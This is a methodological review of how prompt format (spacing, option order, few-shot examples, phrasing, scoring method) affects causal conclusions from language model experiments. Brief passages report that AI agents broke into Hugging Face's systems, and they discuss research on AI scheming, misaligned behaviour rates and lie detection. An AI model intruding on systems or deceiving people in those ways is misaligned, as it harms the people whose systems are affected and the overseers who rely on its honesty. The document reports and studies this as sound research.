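# Prompt-format sensitivity and causal conclusions from language model experiments

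## What a prompt experiment measures and how format can interfere

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To learn why a model behaves as it does, researchers often run a prompt experiment, in which they change one thing in the input text, keep the rest the same, and compare the outputs. They have used this design to look for gender and racial bias, to test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, and to study when models act against their users' wishes. But outputs also change with details that shouldn't matter, such as the spacing, the order of the answer options, or the choice between two synonyms. An apparent effect of a patient's gender, for example, may hold for only one way of writing the prompt, or may come entirely from how the prompt is written.

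### One patient, two versions

A typical example comes from medicine. For *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) collected short patient descriptions (vignettes), removed those about conditions such as ovarian or prostate cancer, and told a language model to swap the patient's gender in the rest and change nothing else. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) reran part of that study in *Compared to What?* and printed one of the vignettes. The patient is a "28F, ex smoker" who weighs 200 pounds, whose arms sometimes ache after a sneeze, and who wonders whether to worry. Swapping the gender takes one edit, F to M, in a text of 58 tokens. The model then answers three yes-or-no questions about each version: whether the patient can manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic or emergency department, and whether the case requires resources such as lab tests or a referral.

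If an answer changes along with the letter, that alone doesn't show that the model treats men and women differently. Yang and colleagues also changed a "somewhat intense ache" to a "fairly intense ache" in the same vignette, a difference no doctor would base a decision on. Models change some answers after rewordings of this kind too, and one small model changed its answers about as often after them as after gender swaps.

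*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, uses this design. Its main comparison changes gender and first name together, and other variants change them separately. In one, Keisha, a 59-year-old woman, becomes a man with the same name. In another, she remains a woman but is renamed Aaliyah. Both names come from the same pool of Black women's names, so the second variant measures the effect of changing the name while gender and race stay the same.

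### What goes in and how the answer comes out

The prompt is the whole input to the model. Researchers usually build it from a template, which *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie et al., 2024) defines as a function with variables that are replaced by text. The item is the single question, vignette or scenario inserted into the template, here the patient with the aching arms. Prompt format is how the prompt is written and laid out, as distinct from the task it poses. It includes spacing, separators, the labels and order of the answer options, and the phrasing of the instructions. The treatment is the factor that the experimenter changes to learn its effect, here the patient's gender.

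Many prompts also contain few-shot examples, which are solved cases placed before the item to show the model what an answer looks like. These examples can be the only instruction. Schulhoff and colleagues give a translation prompt that consists of "Night: Noche" and then "Morning:", with no mention of Spanish. Whoever writes the prompt chooses the examples and their order, and could have chosen differently.

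A model can give different answers to the same prompt. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called the sampling temperature controls how the software picks among them. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token. Above 0, it draws at random, and it picks unlikely tokens more often as the temperature rises. Experimenters therefore sample repeatedly. Yang and colleagues took three answers per prompt at temperature 0.7 and used the majority answer, while *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) repeated every vignette ten times at each of three temperatures. Temperature 0 removes most of this randomness but not the effects of format, because a prompt with different spacing is a different input and yields different probabilities. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for psychologists, also warns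 that the setting with the most repeatable answers may be the least representative of how people ordinarily use the model.

Researchers usually turn a model's output into data in one of two ways. In log-likelihood scoring, they look up the probability that the model assigns to each option ("Yes" and "No", or A to D) and count the most probable one as the answer. Alternatively, they let the model write a reply and extract an answer from it, using either a fixed rule that searches for a certain pattern or an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the reply and classifies it.

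These methods can disagree on whether anything happened. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85. Anyone who compares the probabilities sees a shift, and anyone who compares only the top answers sees "yes" both times. Fixed rules have a failure of their own. A model may give the right answer in words that the rule does not cover, and the rule then marks it wrong, as Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Flaw or Artifact?*

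### The effect of a treatment in a format

Write Y(x, f) for the model's behavior on an item under treatment x in format f. In the example, x = 0 is the original patient and x = 1 the patient with the gender swapped, and Y is 1 if the model recommends a clinic visit and 0 if it does not. (With repeated sampling, Y is the share of samples that recommend one.) The effect of the treatment in format f is an average over items:

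effect in format f = average of [Y(1, f) − Y(0, f)]

Textbook notation has no f. Epidemiologists ordinarily assume that each individual has a single outcome under each exposure, however the exposure came about. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains that when a treatment comes in several versions, an individual may have more than one outcome under what looks like the same treatment, and the causal effect is no longer stable. The second argument in Y(x, f) allows for that possibility.

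A trial with human patients is always missing half of the data, because no patient can both take a drug and not take it. *A survey of methodologies on causal inference methods in meta-analyses* explains this limitation, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. A researcher who works with a language model can avoid this problem by submitting both versions of the same item, an advantage that *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) stresses for simulated survey respondents. However, the researcher still has no data on formats that were not tried.

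Another common measure, the flip rate, is the share of items on which the model's answer differs between two versions of the prompt. If the swap changes the answer from "yes" to "no" for ten patients out of 100 and from "no" to "yes" for ten others, the flip rate is 20% but the average effect is zero. A high flip rate is evidence that the model reacts to the edit, but it doesn't show whether answers shift more in one direction than the other.

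The table below uses invented numbers, for illustration only. Each rate is the share of vignettes for which the model recommends a clinic visit.

| Format | Rate without treatment, x = 0 | Rate with treatment, x = 1 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| B | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The model shows level sensitivity between formats A and B, because switching from A to B raises both the treated and untreated rates by 30 points without changing the difference between them. It shows effect sensitivity between B and C, because the untreated rate is 50% in both formats but the treatment changes the rate in only one. Statisticians call this a treatment-by-format interaction.

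Much of the argument over prompt experiments depends on distinguishing changes in a model's scores from changes in treatment effects. If scores change with the format, that shows level sensitivity, but it doesn't establish that treatment effects change too, though they might. To find out, a researcher has to run both the treated and untreated versions in more than one format. The answer can also depend on the scale used to measure the effect. In percentage points, the effects in formats A and B are equal, but the treatment multiplies the odds of a recommendation by about 2.7 in A and about 2.3 in B.

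### Existence, rate and cause

A study may claim that a behavior can occur, that it occurs at a certain rate, or that a particular factor causes it. Prompt format matters differently for each kind of claim.

One clear instance, in any prompt format, is enough to show that a behavior exists. But a researcher who tried only one format and didn't see the behavior has little reason to conclude that it is absent.

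Level sensitivity affects rate claims because the same model recommends a visit for 20% of untreated patients in format A and 50% in format B. Such claims should name the setting and the evaluation procedure along with the behavior and its rate, as Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) do in *Position*. The evaluation procedure matters because, when they scored the same model replies again with different judge models and cut-off rules, the share they counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

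A cause claim is exposed to effect sensitivity, and also to any difference in format that slips in together with the treatment.

In practice, researchers slide from one of these claims to another. Gupta and colleagues complain that readers often take talk of a model's intentions as an established explanation when the methods mainly document behavior. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) compares current research on AI "scheming" with earlier attempts to teach apes language, and calls for control conditions and less reliance on anecdotes.

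The way researchers find rare behavior adds to the problem. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute typically saw no cases in the first versions of their test scenarios and had to modify the scenarios until some appeared. This is a fair way to show that a behavior can occur, but it can easily mislead researchers about what causes the behavior. Suppose a researcher adjusts a scenario containing a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, and then deletes the threat. Misbehavior will probably drop, but it might have dropped after almost any edit, because the researcher chose the version where it happened to be high.

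### Internal and external validity

These worries are about internal and external validity, two concepts from experimental methodology that Lin applies to language models. An experiment has internal validity if the change in behavior comes from the treatment rather than from something that varied along with it. It has external validity if the causal relationship holds beyond the conditions of the study.

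In the invented table, a researcher who writes the untreated prompts in format A and the treated ones in format B will find a rise from 20% to 70%. This comparison lacks internal validity because 30 of those 50 points come from the format. Lin gives a real example from cultural psychology, in which Li and Qi prompted in Chinese for simulated Chinese subjects and in English for simulated Americans, so the effects of culture and language can't be separated. The remedy is a factorial design, which varies the factors independently, here by running both identities in both languages.

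A more careful researcher runs everything in format A and finds a 20-point effect. That result is correct for format A but wrong for format C. Lin holds that causal claims must often be limited to the form "Under this exact wording, manipulation X affects output Y" until someone has shown that the effect holds under other wordings. Lin says researchers rarely check this. The same caution applies across models and across versions of one model.

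Using the same format in both arms of the experiment addresses the first failure but not the second. It is also harder than it sounds, because the treatment is text, and changing it always changes some of the wording.

### Why researchers work from the outside

Most outsiders cannot get around these problems by looking inside the model, because they have only what auditors call black-box access, which lets them send in text and read the output. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third parties' access to model internals as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that external evaluators tend to get days rather than weeks for the work. Even token probabilities may be unavailable. Yang and colleagues point out that their most sensitive measures need these probabilities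 and so cannot run on a closed model such as Claude.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write that companies resist opening up further because of trade secrecy and privacy. They recount that after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation lasted six days, and the three investigators could not even query the main model involved.

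Goyal and colleagues also simulated audits to test how much deeper access to a model helps. Access to one internal layer accounted for most of the improvement in detecting lies in language models' replies. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access in estimating the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, which is similar to what a gender swap measures. Those classifiers were small and trained on synthetic data, so the result applies only loosely to large language models. Still, it gives some reason to think that using many well-designed prompts is a worthwhile way to study bias, even without access to a model's internals.

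### Five views

Researchers disagree about how format sensitivity affects causal claims. Hua and colleagues hold that scoring methods create most of the sensitivity, and that models are steadier than the published figures suggest. Yang and colleagues hold that every edit changes more than the factor under study, so its measured effect means little until someone compares it with the effect of a harmless rewording. Lin, drawing on work by Gui and Toubia, describes models that infer a whole new situation from a changed detail. On this view, rewording a prompt changes the information the model receives. A statistical view treats the prompts in a study as a sample from all those the researcher could have written, much as *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) treats a benchmark's subtasks as random draws from a pool. Järviniemi and colleagues measure changes in behavior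 rather than absolute rates, which fits the view that effects can stay stable across formats even when rates change.

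## How much spacing, option order, examples and phrasing change results

Most of the evidence for format sensitivity comes from comparing a model's scores under different prompts on tests with known answers. Published differences range from a point or two to more than 80 points. The range is wide partly because studies report different kinds of gap, and the gap between the best and worst prompts in a large pool is usually much bigger than the gap between two random prompts.

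### Few-shot examples

Some of the first dramatic results came from GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had it label film reviews as positive or negative. They used a version with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, and a rough measure of its size). They drew ten sets of four labeled reviews and placed each set before the test review in all 24 possible orders. Reordering the same four reviews could move the model's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%, on a task where guessing scores about 50%.

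Zhao and colleagues traced these swings to three biases. GPT-3 tended to predict labels that were frequent among the examples, labels that appeared near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training text. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, GPT-3 labeled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although half were positive.

Often the model could still distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, but the cut-off between the two labels was in the wrong place. With one prompt, accuracy reached 94% when the researchers required a 68% probability of "Positive" instead of 50%. Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures the bias by replacing the review with a placeholder with no content, such as "N/A". After one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. The method divides each label's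 probability for a review by its probability for the placeholder, and picks the label with the larger result. A review that scores 60% positive is then labelled negative, because 60/61.8 is smaller than 40/38.2. Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

A misplaced cut-off is a case of level sensitivity, but it can also hide an effect. If a prompt already makes the model answer "negative" almost every time, a treatment that makes negative answers more likely can barely increase their share.

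*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested the 24 orders of four examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes and found no sign that some orders are better across models. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version. Between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion versions of GPT-3, the rank correlation of the orders was 0.05, so an order's rank in one model barely predicted its rank in the other. Larger size reduced the variation on only some tasks. On film reviews, the standard deviation of accuracy fell from 10.7 points in the smaller GPT-3 to 0.6 in the larger, but when the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, the larger model's standard deviation was still 7.3 points. Calibration raised the scores but did not remove the variation.

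More recent models vary less, at least in the typical case. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models of up to 27 billion parameters, along with GPT-5 nano, on classification, exam and mathematics questions. Each task used ten sets of examples, with each set run in ten orders. On average, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 2.0 points when a set was reordered and 2.3 points when a different set was used. The prompts held 8 to 28 examples rather than four, so these results are only loosely comparable with those from 2021. GPT-5 nano varied about as much as the average open model, by 2.3 points for order and 2.0 for the choice of examples. Good orders still didn't transfer between problem sets. The order that worked best on one set of mathematics problems did about as well as a random order on another.

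### Instructions

Other early experiments found the reverse, that changes that ought to matter made little difference. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, used natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a second sentence follows from it. They wrote more than 30 templates. Some explained the task properly, and some asked for a different one, such as deciding whether the passage was sports news. Others added an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes, or added nothing.

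Given a few solved examples, models from 235 million parameters up to the largest GPT-3 did about as well with the irrelevant remark as with a proper instruction. Most of the smaller models were trained on the examples, while GPT-3 only saw them in its prompt. Misleading instructions hurt some models and not others, and most did much worse with no text between the two sentences. Without any examples, T0++, a model trained to follow instructions, scored 78% both when asked whether the second sentence was justified and when asked whether it was grammatical. A model that actually judged grammar would have scored 52.7%.

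The words the model had to answer with mattered far more. Reversing "yes" and "no", so that "no" meant that the sentence follows, lowered median accuracy by 22.2 points for ALBERT, a small model, with 32 training examples. Another model often did better with an irrelevant question answered by "yes" or "no" than with a proper instruction answered by "cat" or "dog".

Webson and Pavlick took this as a reason to doubt that models understand instructions as people do. Their argument assumed that people would fail when given irrelevant instructions, but a later experiment showed that they don't. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave the same kinds of prompt to paid online workers. With one irrelevant remark in the prompt, the workers scored 79% on the inference task and GPT-4 scored 75%. Both people and models seem to fall back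 on the task that the two sentences suggest. When the instructions were misleading, however, the workers did what they were asked, while the older models tended to carry on with inference. GPT-4 behaved more like the workers, though its behavior varied a lot from one instruction to the next.

The 2021 finding therefore holds for the models of its time, but half of it was never evidence of misunderstanding, and the other half had begun to weaken by GPT-4. It still helps researchers interpret prompt experiments. If changing an instruction has no effect, the model may have inferred the task from the rest of the prompt.

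### Spacing and separators

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) built a tool called FormatSpread in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. It measures, in three steps, how much a model's score changes with details such as a colon or a line break, which almost nobody would expect to change the meaning of a question.

The first is a grammar that defines which formats count as equivalent. A format consists of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. Another string, such as a line break or a pair of vertical bars, joins the fields. If the prompt lists options, the grammar also covers their numbering (letters, digits or Roman numerals) and the punctuation around each number (parentheses, brackets or a full stop). Two formats are equivalent if they have the same fields in the same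 arrangement with the same descriptors, and differ only in spacing, separators, capitalization and numbering. Other rules exclude combinations that nobody would write. If the options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction changes to match.

The tool then randomly samples formats equivalent to the task's original format. Sclar and colleagues kept the few-shot examples and their order fixed to separate the effects of layout from those described above.

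The last step is to find the best and worst formats in the sample. Testing 320 formats on 1,000 items each would take 320,000 model calls per task. FormatSpread uses a method called Thompson sampling to divide a smaller, fixed number of calls among the formats. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over the format's true accuracy, based on the right and wrong answers so far. In each round, it draws a random value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new items, and updates that format's distribution. Promising formats therefore get more tests than poor ones. After half the calls, it searches for the lowest accuracy in the same way, reusing the earlier results. It then reports its estimates of the highest and lowest accuracy, and the difference between them is the spread. With 51,200 calls, the estimated spread came within one point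 of the true spread, while dividing the calls equally among the formats came within four.

Sclar and colleagues applied this to 53 classification tasks. Their headline figure is a gap of 76 points for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The paper reports at least one larger gap, but typical gaps are much smaller.

| Models and search | Scoring | Median spread | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 and Falcon models, 10 formats per task | Most probable option | 7.5 points | Over 70 points |
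| LLaMA-2-70B, 320 formats per task | Most probable option | 17.1 points | 87.6 points |
| GPT-3.5, 320 formats per task | Match with the written answer | 6.4 points | 56.2 points |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because a spread is a maximum minus a minimum, which can grow but not shrink as more formats are sampled. Going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least five points to the spread on about 17% of tasks. For a researcher who has written one reasonable prompt, the standard deviation is more informative. Across 500 formats, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 had a median standard deviation of about four points per task.

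Single edits occasionally changed accuracy greatly. In a task that involved sorting passages by type of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. When the researchers scored written answers by exact match instead, removing the colons lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 33.2%. Exact matching also produced larger spreads overall, with medians of 12 to 28 points depending on the model, partly because the models stopped giving any valid option in some formats. This gives some support to Hua and colleagues' claim that scoring creates much of the sensitivity, although spreads remained when Sclar and colleagues compared option probabilities.

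Good formats were hard to predict by looking at them. A format that beat another in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 also beat it in the 13-billion version only 57% of the time, against 50% by chance. The choice of format can also reverse a comparison between models. When either the 13-billion or the 70-billion LLaMA-2 led the other by at least two points in one format, the trailing model led by at least two points in another format about 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so a researcher who tested only one of the two formats would have had no warning of the reversal.

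### Option order and labels

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question is another arbitrary choice. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five sets of questions and reported gaps of roughly 13 to 75 points between the best and worst orders.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka took each question separately and, knowing the correct answer, looked for an option order that made the model right and one that made it wrong. GPT-4's smallest gap between the resulting best and worst scores was 13.1 points, on a logical deduction task where it ordinarily scored 92.3%. Its success therefore depended on the order in about one question in eight. Applying one new order throughout the test would change the score by less, since questions gained and questions lost would partly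 cancel. The researchers suspect that order decides the answer mainly when the model is uncertain between two or three plausible options.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, did measure changes in the score. They moved the correct answer to the same position in every question of MMLU, a large exam-style test, and repeated this for each position. These are the accuracies of two of the models, in percent:

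| Position of the correct answer | LLaMA-30B | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original test | 53.1 | 67.2 |
| Always A | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Always B | 54.1 | 68.5 |
| Always C | 50.1 | 74.2 |
| Always D | 41.2 | 60.9 |

LLaMA-30B trailed by 14 points in the original test but led by three when the correct answer was always A. On a sample where each letter was correct equally often, it chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%.

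A model that favors option A might favor the first position or the letter itself, and ordinary prompts can't separate the two because A always comes first. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested two variants. In one, they shuffled the letters, so the first option might be labeled C. In the other, they removed the letters and had the model choose among the texts of the options. To measure bias, they grouped questions by the letter of the correct answer, calculated the share the model got right in each group, and took the standard deviation of those shares. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points in the ordinary format, 5.1 with shuffled letters, and 1.0 with no letters. From this and similar results across 20 models, they concluded that the letter is the main cause of the bias. They also found position bias, but it varied irregularly between models and tasks.

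The drop from 5.5 to 1.0 may not be due to the letters alone, because removing them also changes how the model answers and how the researcher reads the answer. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) repeated a shuffling test from the earlier work and found that the change in bias varied too much between models to rule out position as a cause. When they replaced A to D with symbols such as a dollar sign, or with rare characters, accuracy fell in every model and most models became more biased, which a fixed preference for the letter A cannot explain.

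Alzahrani and colleagues mainly studied leaderboards, which rank models by score. Changing the order of the options, their symbols or the scoring method moved some models by up to eight places. Among 11 models they studied closely, Yi-6b dropped from third to seventh or eighth under some of the changes, while Mistral-7b and Llama2-7b never moved by more than two places.

Newer models still show this bias, but it may have little effect on average scores. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four positions and found that some models avoided D. The ordinary test scores were still very close to the average over the four positions, because the test had roughly equal numbers of correct answers at each letter. An experiment that always lists "refer the patient" as option A lacks this balance, so the bias could distort its results.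 There is also doubt about what studies of selection bias measured. *Look at the Text* (2024) points out that many of them looked only at the first token of the answer, and that written answers may be steadier.

### Opinions and values

Unlike exam questions, opinion questions have no correct answer to steer the model toward the same option in every format, and researchers often treat the model's answers as a measurement of its values.

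The Political Compass Test is popular for measuring the political views of language models. It has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", with four levels of agreement and no neutral option. The answers place the respondent on a left–right scale and a libertarian–authoritarian scale. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier papers that had given the test to language models. Ten of those papers used prompts meant to force the model to pick an option.

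Without that pressure, models often declined. Four of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested gave no valid answers, and the most compliant gave valid answers for 76% of the propositions. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95% stressed that the model couldn't hold opinions. The kind of pressure also mattered. The Llama 2 models complied with a plain request to pick one option, but stopped complying when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job.

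Röttger and colleagues then tested the two models that gave the most valid answers, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, with ten versions of the opening question that differed by a word or two. Mistral switched between agreement and disagreement across versions on 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 did so on 23. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, rather than asking how it "perceives" the proposition, moved its position on the economic scale from −1.5 to −3.2 and on the social scale from −1.9 to −4.4. For both models, the results from the two most distant paraphrases were further apart than the test's website placed Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

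Yet both models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant under every paraphrase. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar point in defense of the test, citing work by Rozado that found models leaning in a consistent direction across different questionnaires. The paraphrase results support the claim that GPT-3.5 leaned left under forced choice, but not a claim about how far it leaned, because that changed with the wording.

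Format also affects the answers of more capable models. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five such models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the scale, so that the options ran from "not at all important" to "very important", and asked for either an option's number or its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data. Researchers who used only one of these layouts could therefore mistake its effect for a cultural leaning.

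Rewording alone appears to change answers less in some recent models. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) wrote 200 opinion questions, had people check five paraphrases of each, and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither" as answers. This kind of stability can be measured without a correct answer, as *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Sanvito and colleagues, 2025) also does for classification. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 3 70B the least. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered consistently across paraphrases but disagreed more often with the other models. Alhetelah and Ahmad attribute stability more to training methods and reasoning design than to size, but a comparison of five models that differ in all of these respects at once can't really establish that.

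The most direct comparison of factual and opinion questions is *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, July 2026). The researchers tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at temperature 0, using three sets of questions with fixed answers and three sets about opinions or values. They applied seven kinds of change to the prompts and, for each question and kind of change, calculated consistency, the share of prompt versions that received the most common answer. If eight of ten versions get the answer "agree", consistency is 80%.

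| Kind of change | Questions with fixed answers | Opinion and value questions |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 94.3% | 92.8% |
| Spelling mistakes | 93.8% | 91.7% |
| Paraphrase | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| Different option labels | 82.7% | 77.1% |
| Layout | 87.3% | 74.3% |
| Option order | 48.5% | 32.8% |

Rewording had little effect on either kind of question, but changing the layout or how the answers were presented had a much larger effect, especially on opinion questions. A model can therefore pass a paraphrase test and still give unstable answers when the options are reordered. Kamal and colleagues also found that the models differed in which changes affected them most, so a single robustness score would not show which changes a given model is sensitive to.

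The figures for option order need some caution. With four options, consistency cannot fall below 25%, so 32.8% is close to the minimum. A model that always chose the letter A, regardless of the text beside it, would produce such a figure. But so would a model that never changed its opinion, if the researchers compared letters without tracing them back to the options, because shuffling changes the letter beside each opinion. Kamal and colleagues say that they translated substituted labels back and tracked the correct answer where there was one, but they do not say how they matched shuffled answers to opinion questions. The other rows don't have this problem, and the gap between wording and layout remains when the last row is excluded.

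### Scores, comparisons and effects

Most of these experiments establish only level sensitivity. Zhao and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Pezeshkpour and Hruschka showed that accuracy or individual answers depend on the format. Röttger and colleagues, Alhetelah and Ahmad, and Kamal and colleagues showed the same for stated opinions, as did Khan and colleagues with their survey questions. None of these tests included a treatment whose effect could change with the format.

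A second group of results shows that changing the format can change how models compare. LLaMA-30B overtook GPT-3.5-turbo when Zheng and colleagues moved the correct answers to A. Sclar and colleagues found that the order of the LLaMA-2 models reversed, and Alzahrani and colleagues found that whole rankings changed. Lu and colleagues' near-zero correlation between models fits the same pattern. In each case, a change of format affected one model more than another, so a difference measured in one format did not hold in another. However, it would be a mistake to apply the 14% reversal rate to experiments on a single model. Two models may have quite different format biases, but a gender swap gives one model two nearly identical prompts, so more of the bias should cancel.

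There is less evidence on effects within one model. Webson and Pavlick tested whether the meaning of the instruction had an effect, and in many models they found one close to zero when they compared instructions with irrelevant remarks. Their main comparisons did not test whether the effect stayed the same when the layout changed.

Khan and colleagues came closer with a simulated hiring task. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in opposing cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked models which version they preferred. A model's preference for one version over the other is a treatment effect, and the researchers measured it in several ways, such as having the model compare the letters directly or rate each separately. They report that these preferences were also unstable. They then revisited a study by Mazeika and colleagues in which models chose between outcomes such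 as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. The main findings did not replicate once the models could answer that they were indifferent. In both cases the estimated effect changed with how the researchers asked, but adding an option or switching from comparing to rating alters the task more than a new separator does, so neither result shows how spacing or option order alone would change a treatment effect.

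## The view that scoring methods create most of the sensitivity

When a model's score falls after a change of format, either the model gave worse answers or the scorer failed to recognize good ones. Hua and colleagues argue that scoring failures are to blame far more often than researchers had assumed. They found it odd that models trained on instructions in many different wordings did so badly with a new one. They also noticed that earlier studies mostly relied on log-likelihood scoring or on fixed rules for extracting the answer. If they are right, many of the large score gaps between formats reported in the literature, including some found with FormatSpread, are measurement errors.

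### How scorers reject right answers

NarrativeQA, a test with questions about stories, provides a simple example. Suppose the answer key has "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years". Any reader would accept that answer, but the test's usual scorer gives it 0.5 out of 1 because it measures how many words the answer shares with the key. Now suppose that one prompt template tends to produce digits and another number words. The second template will get a lower average score, and the model will seem to understand stories less well in that format.

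Log-likelihood scoring can also fail when the prompt tells the model to begin its answer with something other than the option letter. One of the multiple-choice templates that Hua and colleagues used tells the model to reply "I have chosen option", followed by its choice. A model that obeys will begin with "I". If the scorer compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token, it is comparing four unlikely continuations, and the most probable of them may not be the option the model would have named a few words later.

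They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three closed ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on three multiple-choice science tests and three free-answer tests, which covered stories, mathematics and short factual questions. Each test had 12 templates, which differed in the wording of the instruction, the option labels and the requested reply format. Where a customary scoring method existed, they compared it with an LLM judge, which was given the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the two answers matched. They ran the models at temperature 0, so random sampling could not cause differences between templates.

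### Variance and rankings under an LLM judge

The contrast was greatest for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% (chance level) to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper also reports a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which is impossible with a standard deviation that small and may be a misprint for 1.7. Of the four open models, only Qwen2 was about as steady under log-likelihood scoring as under the judge.

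The model rankings also became more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means the models rank in the same order under both templates.

| Test | Customary scoring | LLM judge, same models | LLM judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
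| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The middle column is the fairer comparison for the first three tests, where only the four open models had log-likelihood scores. Adding three clearly stronger closed models makes any ranking look more stable, because those three stay on top whatever the template. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the order of the four open models still changed a good deal across templates when the judge scored the answers.

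The MATH row shows that rule-based scoring can work as well as a judge. The MATH scorer simplifies each expression and checks whether it is mathematically equivalent to the key, so it accepts a right answer in many forms. On ARC-Challenge, replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge changed no model's average by more than a point.

Hua and colleagues also tested two older models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, scoring with the judge cut the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%. They conclude that most of the sensitivity was never in the models, so recent models didn't fix it. Many of Sclar and colleagues' results come from LLaMA-2 models, and on this view, comparing option probabilities contributed to the sensitivity they found.

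### The human check

Three students who didn't know the topic of the study graded 3,600 replies, which covered 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's (Cohen's kappa was 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was lowest, at 0.67, on the questions about stories, where the students also disagreed most with each other.

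Hua and colleagues cite the students' grades as further evidence that templates have little effect. On 73% of the questions, the model was right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. On the other 27%, it was right under some templates and wrong under others, and on GPQA Diamond this share was 48%. A question counts as mixed even if only one template gives a different result, and on MATH the few-shot examples changed along with the template. Because people did the grading, a rigid scorer can't explain these changes.

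The study also kept the options in their original order in its multiple-choice templates, so it doesn't address the order effects that Zheng and colleagues measured.

### Judges have prompts too

An LLM judge has its own prompt, and changing that prompt may change its verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026) replies directly to Hua and colleagues that if a judge makes a test less sensitive to prompt format, the sensitivity the judge adds must still be measured. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) reports that the scores of 17 LLM judges shifted with the format of the numerical rating scale, and that stating the maximum score explicitly made them more stable. The judges in that experiment awarded points, which leaves more room for variation than deciding whether a reply matches a known answer.

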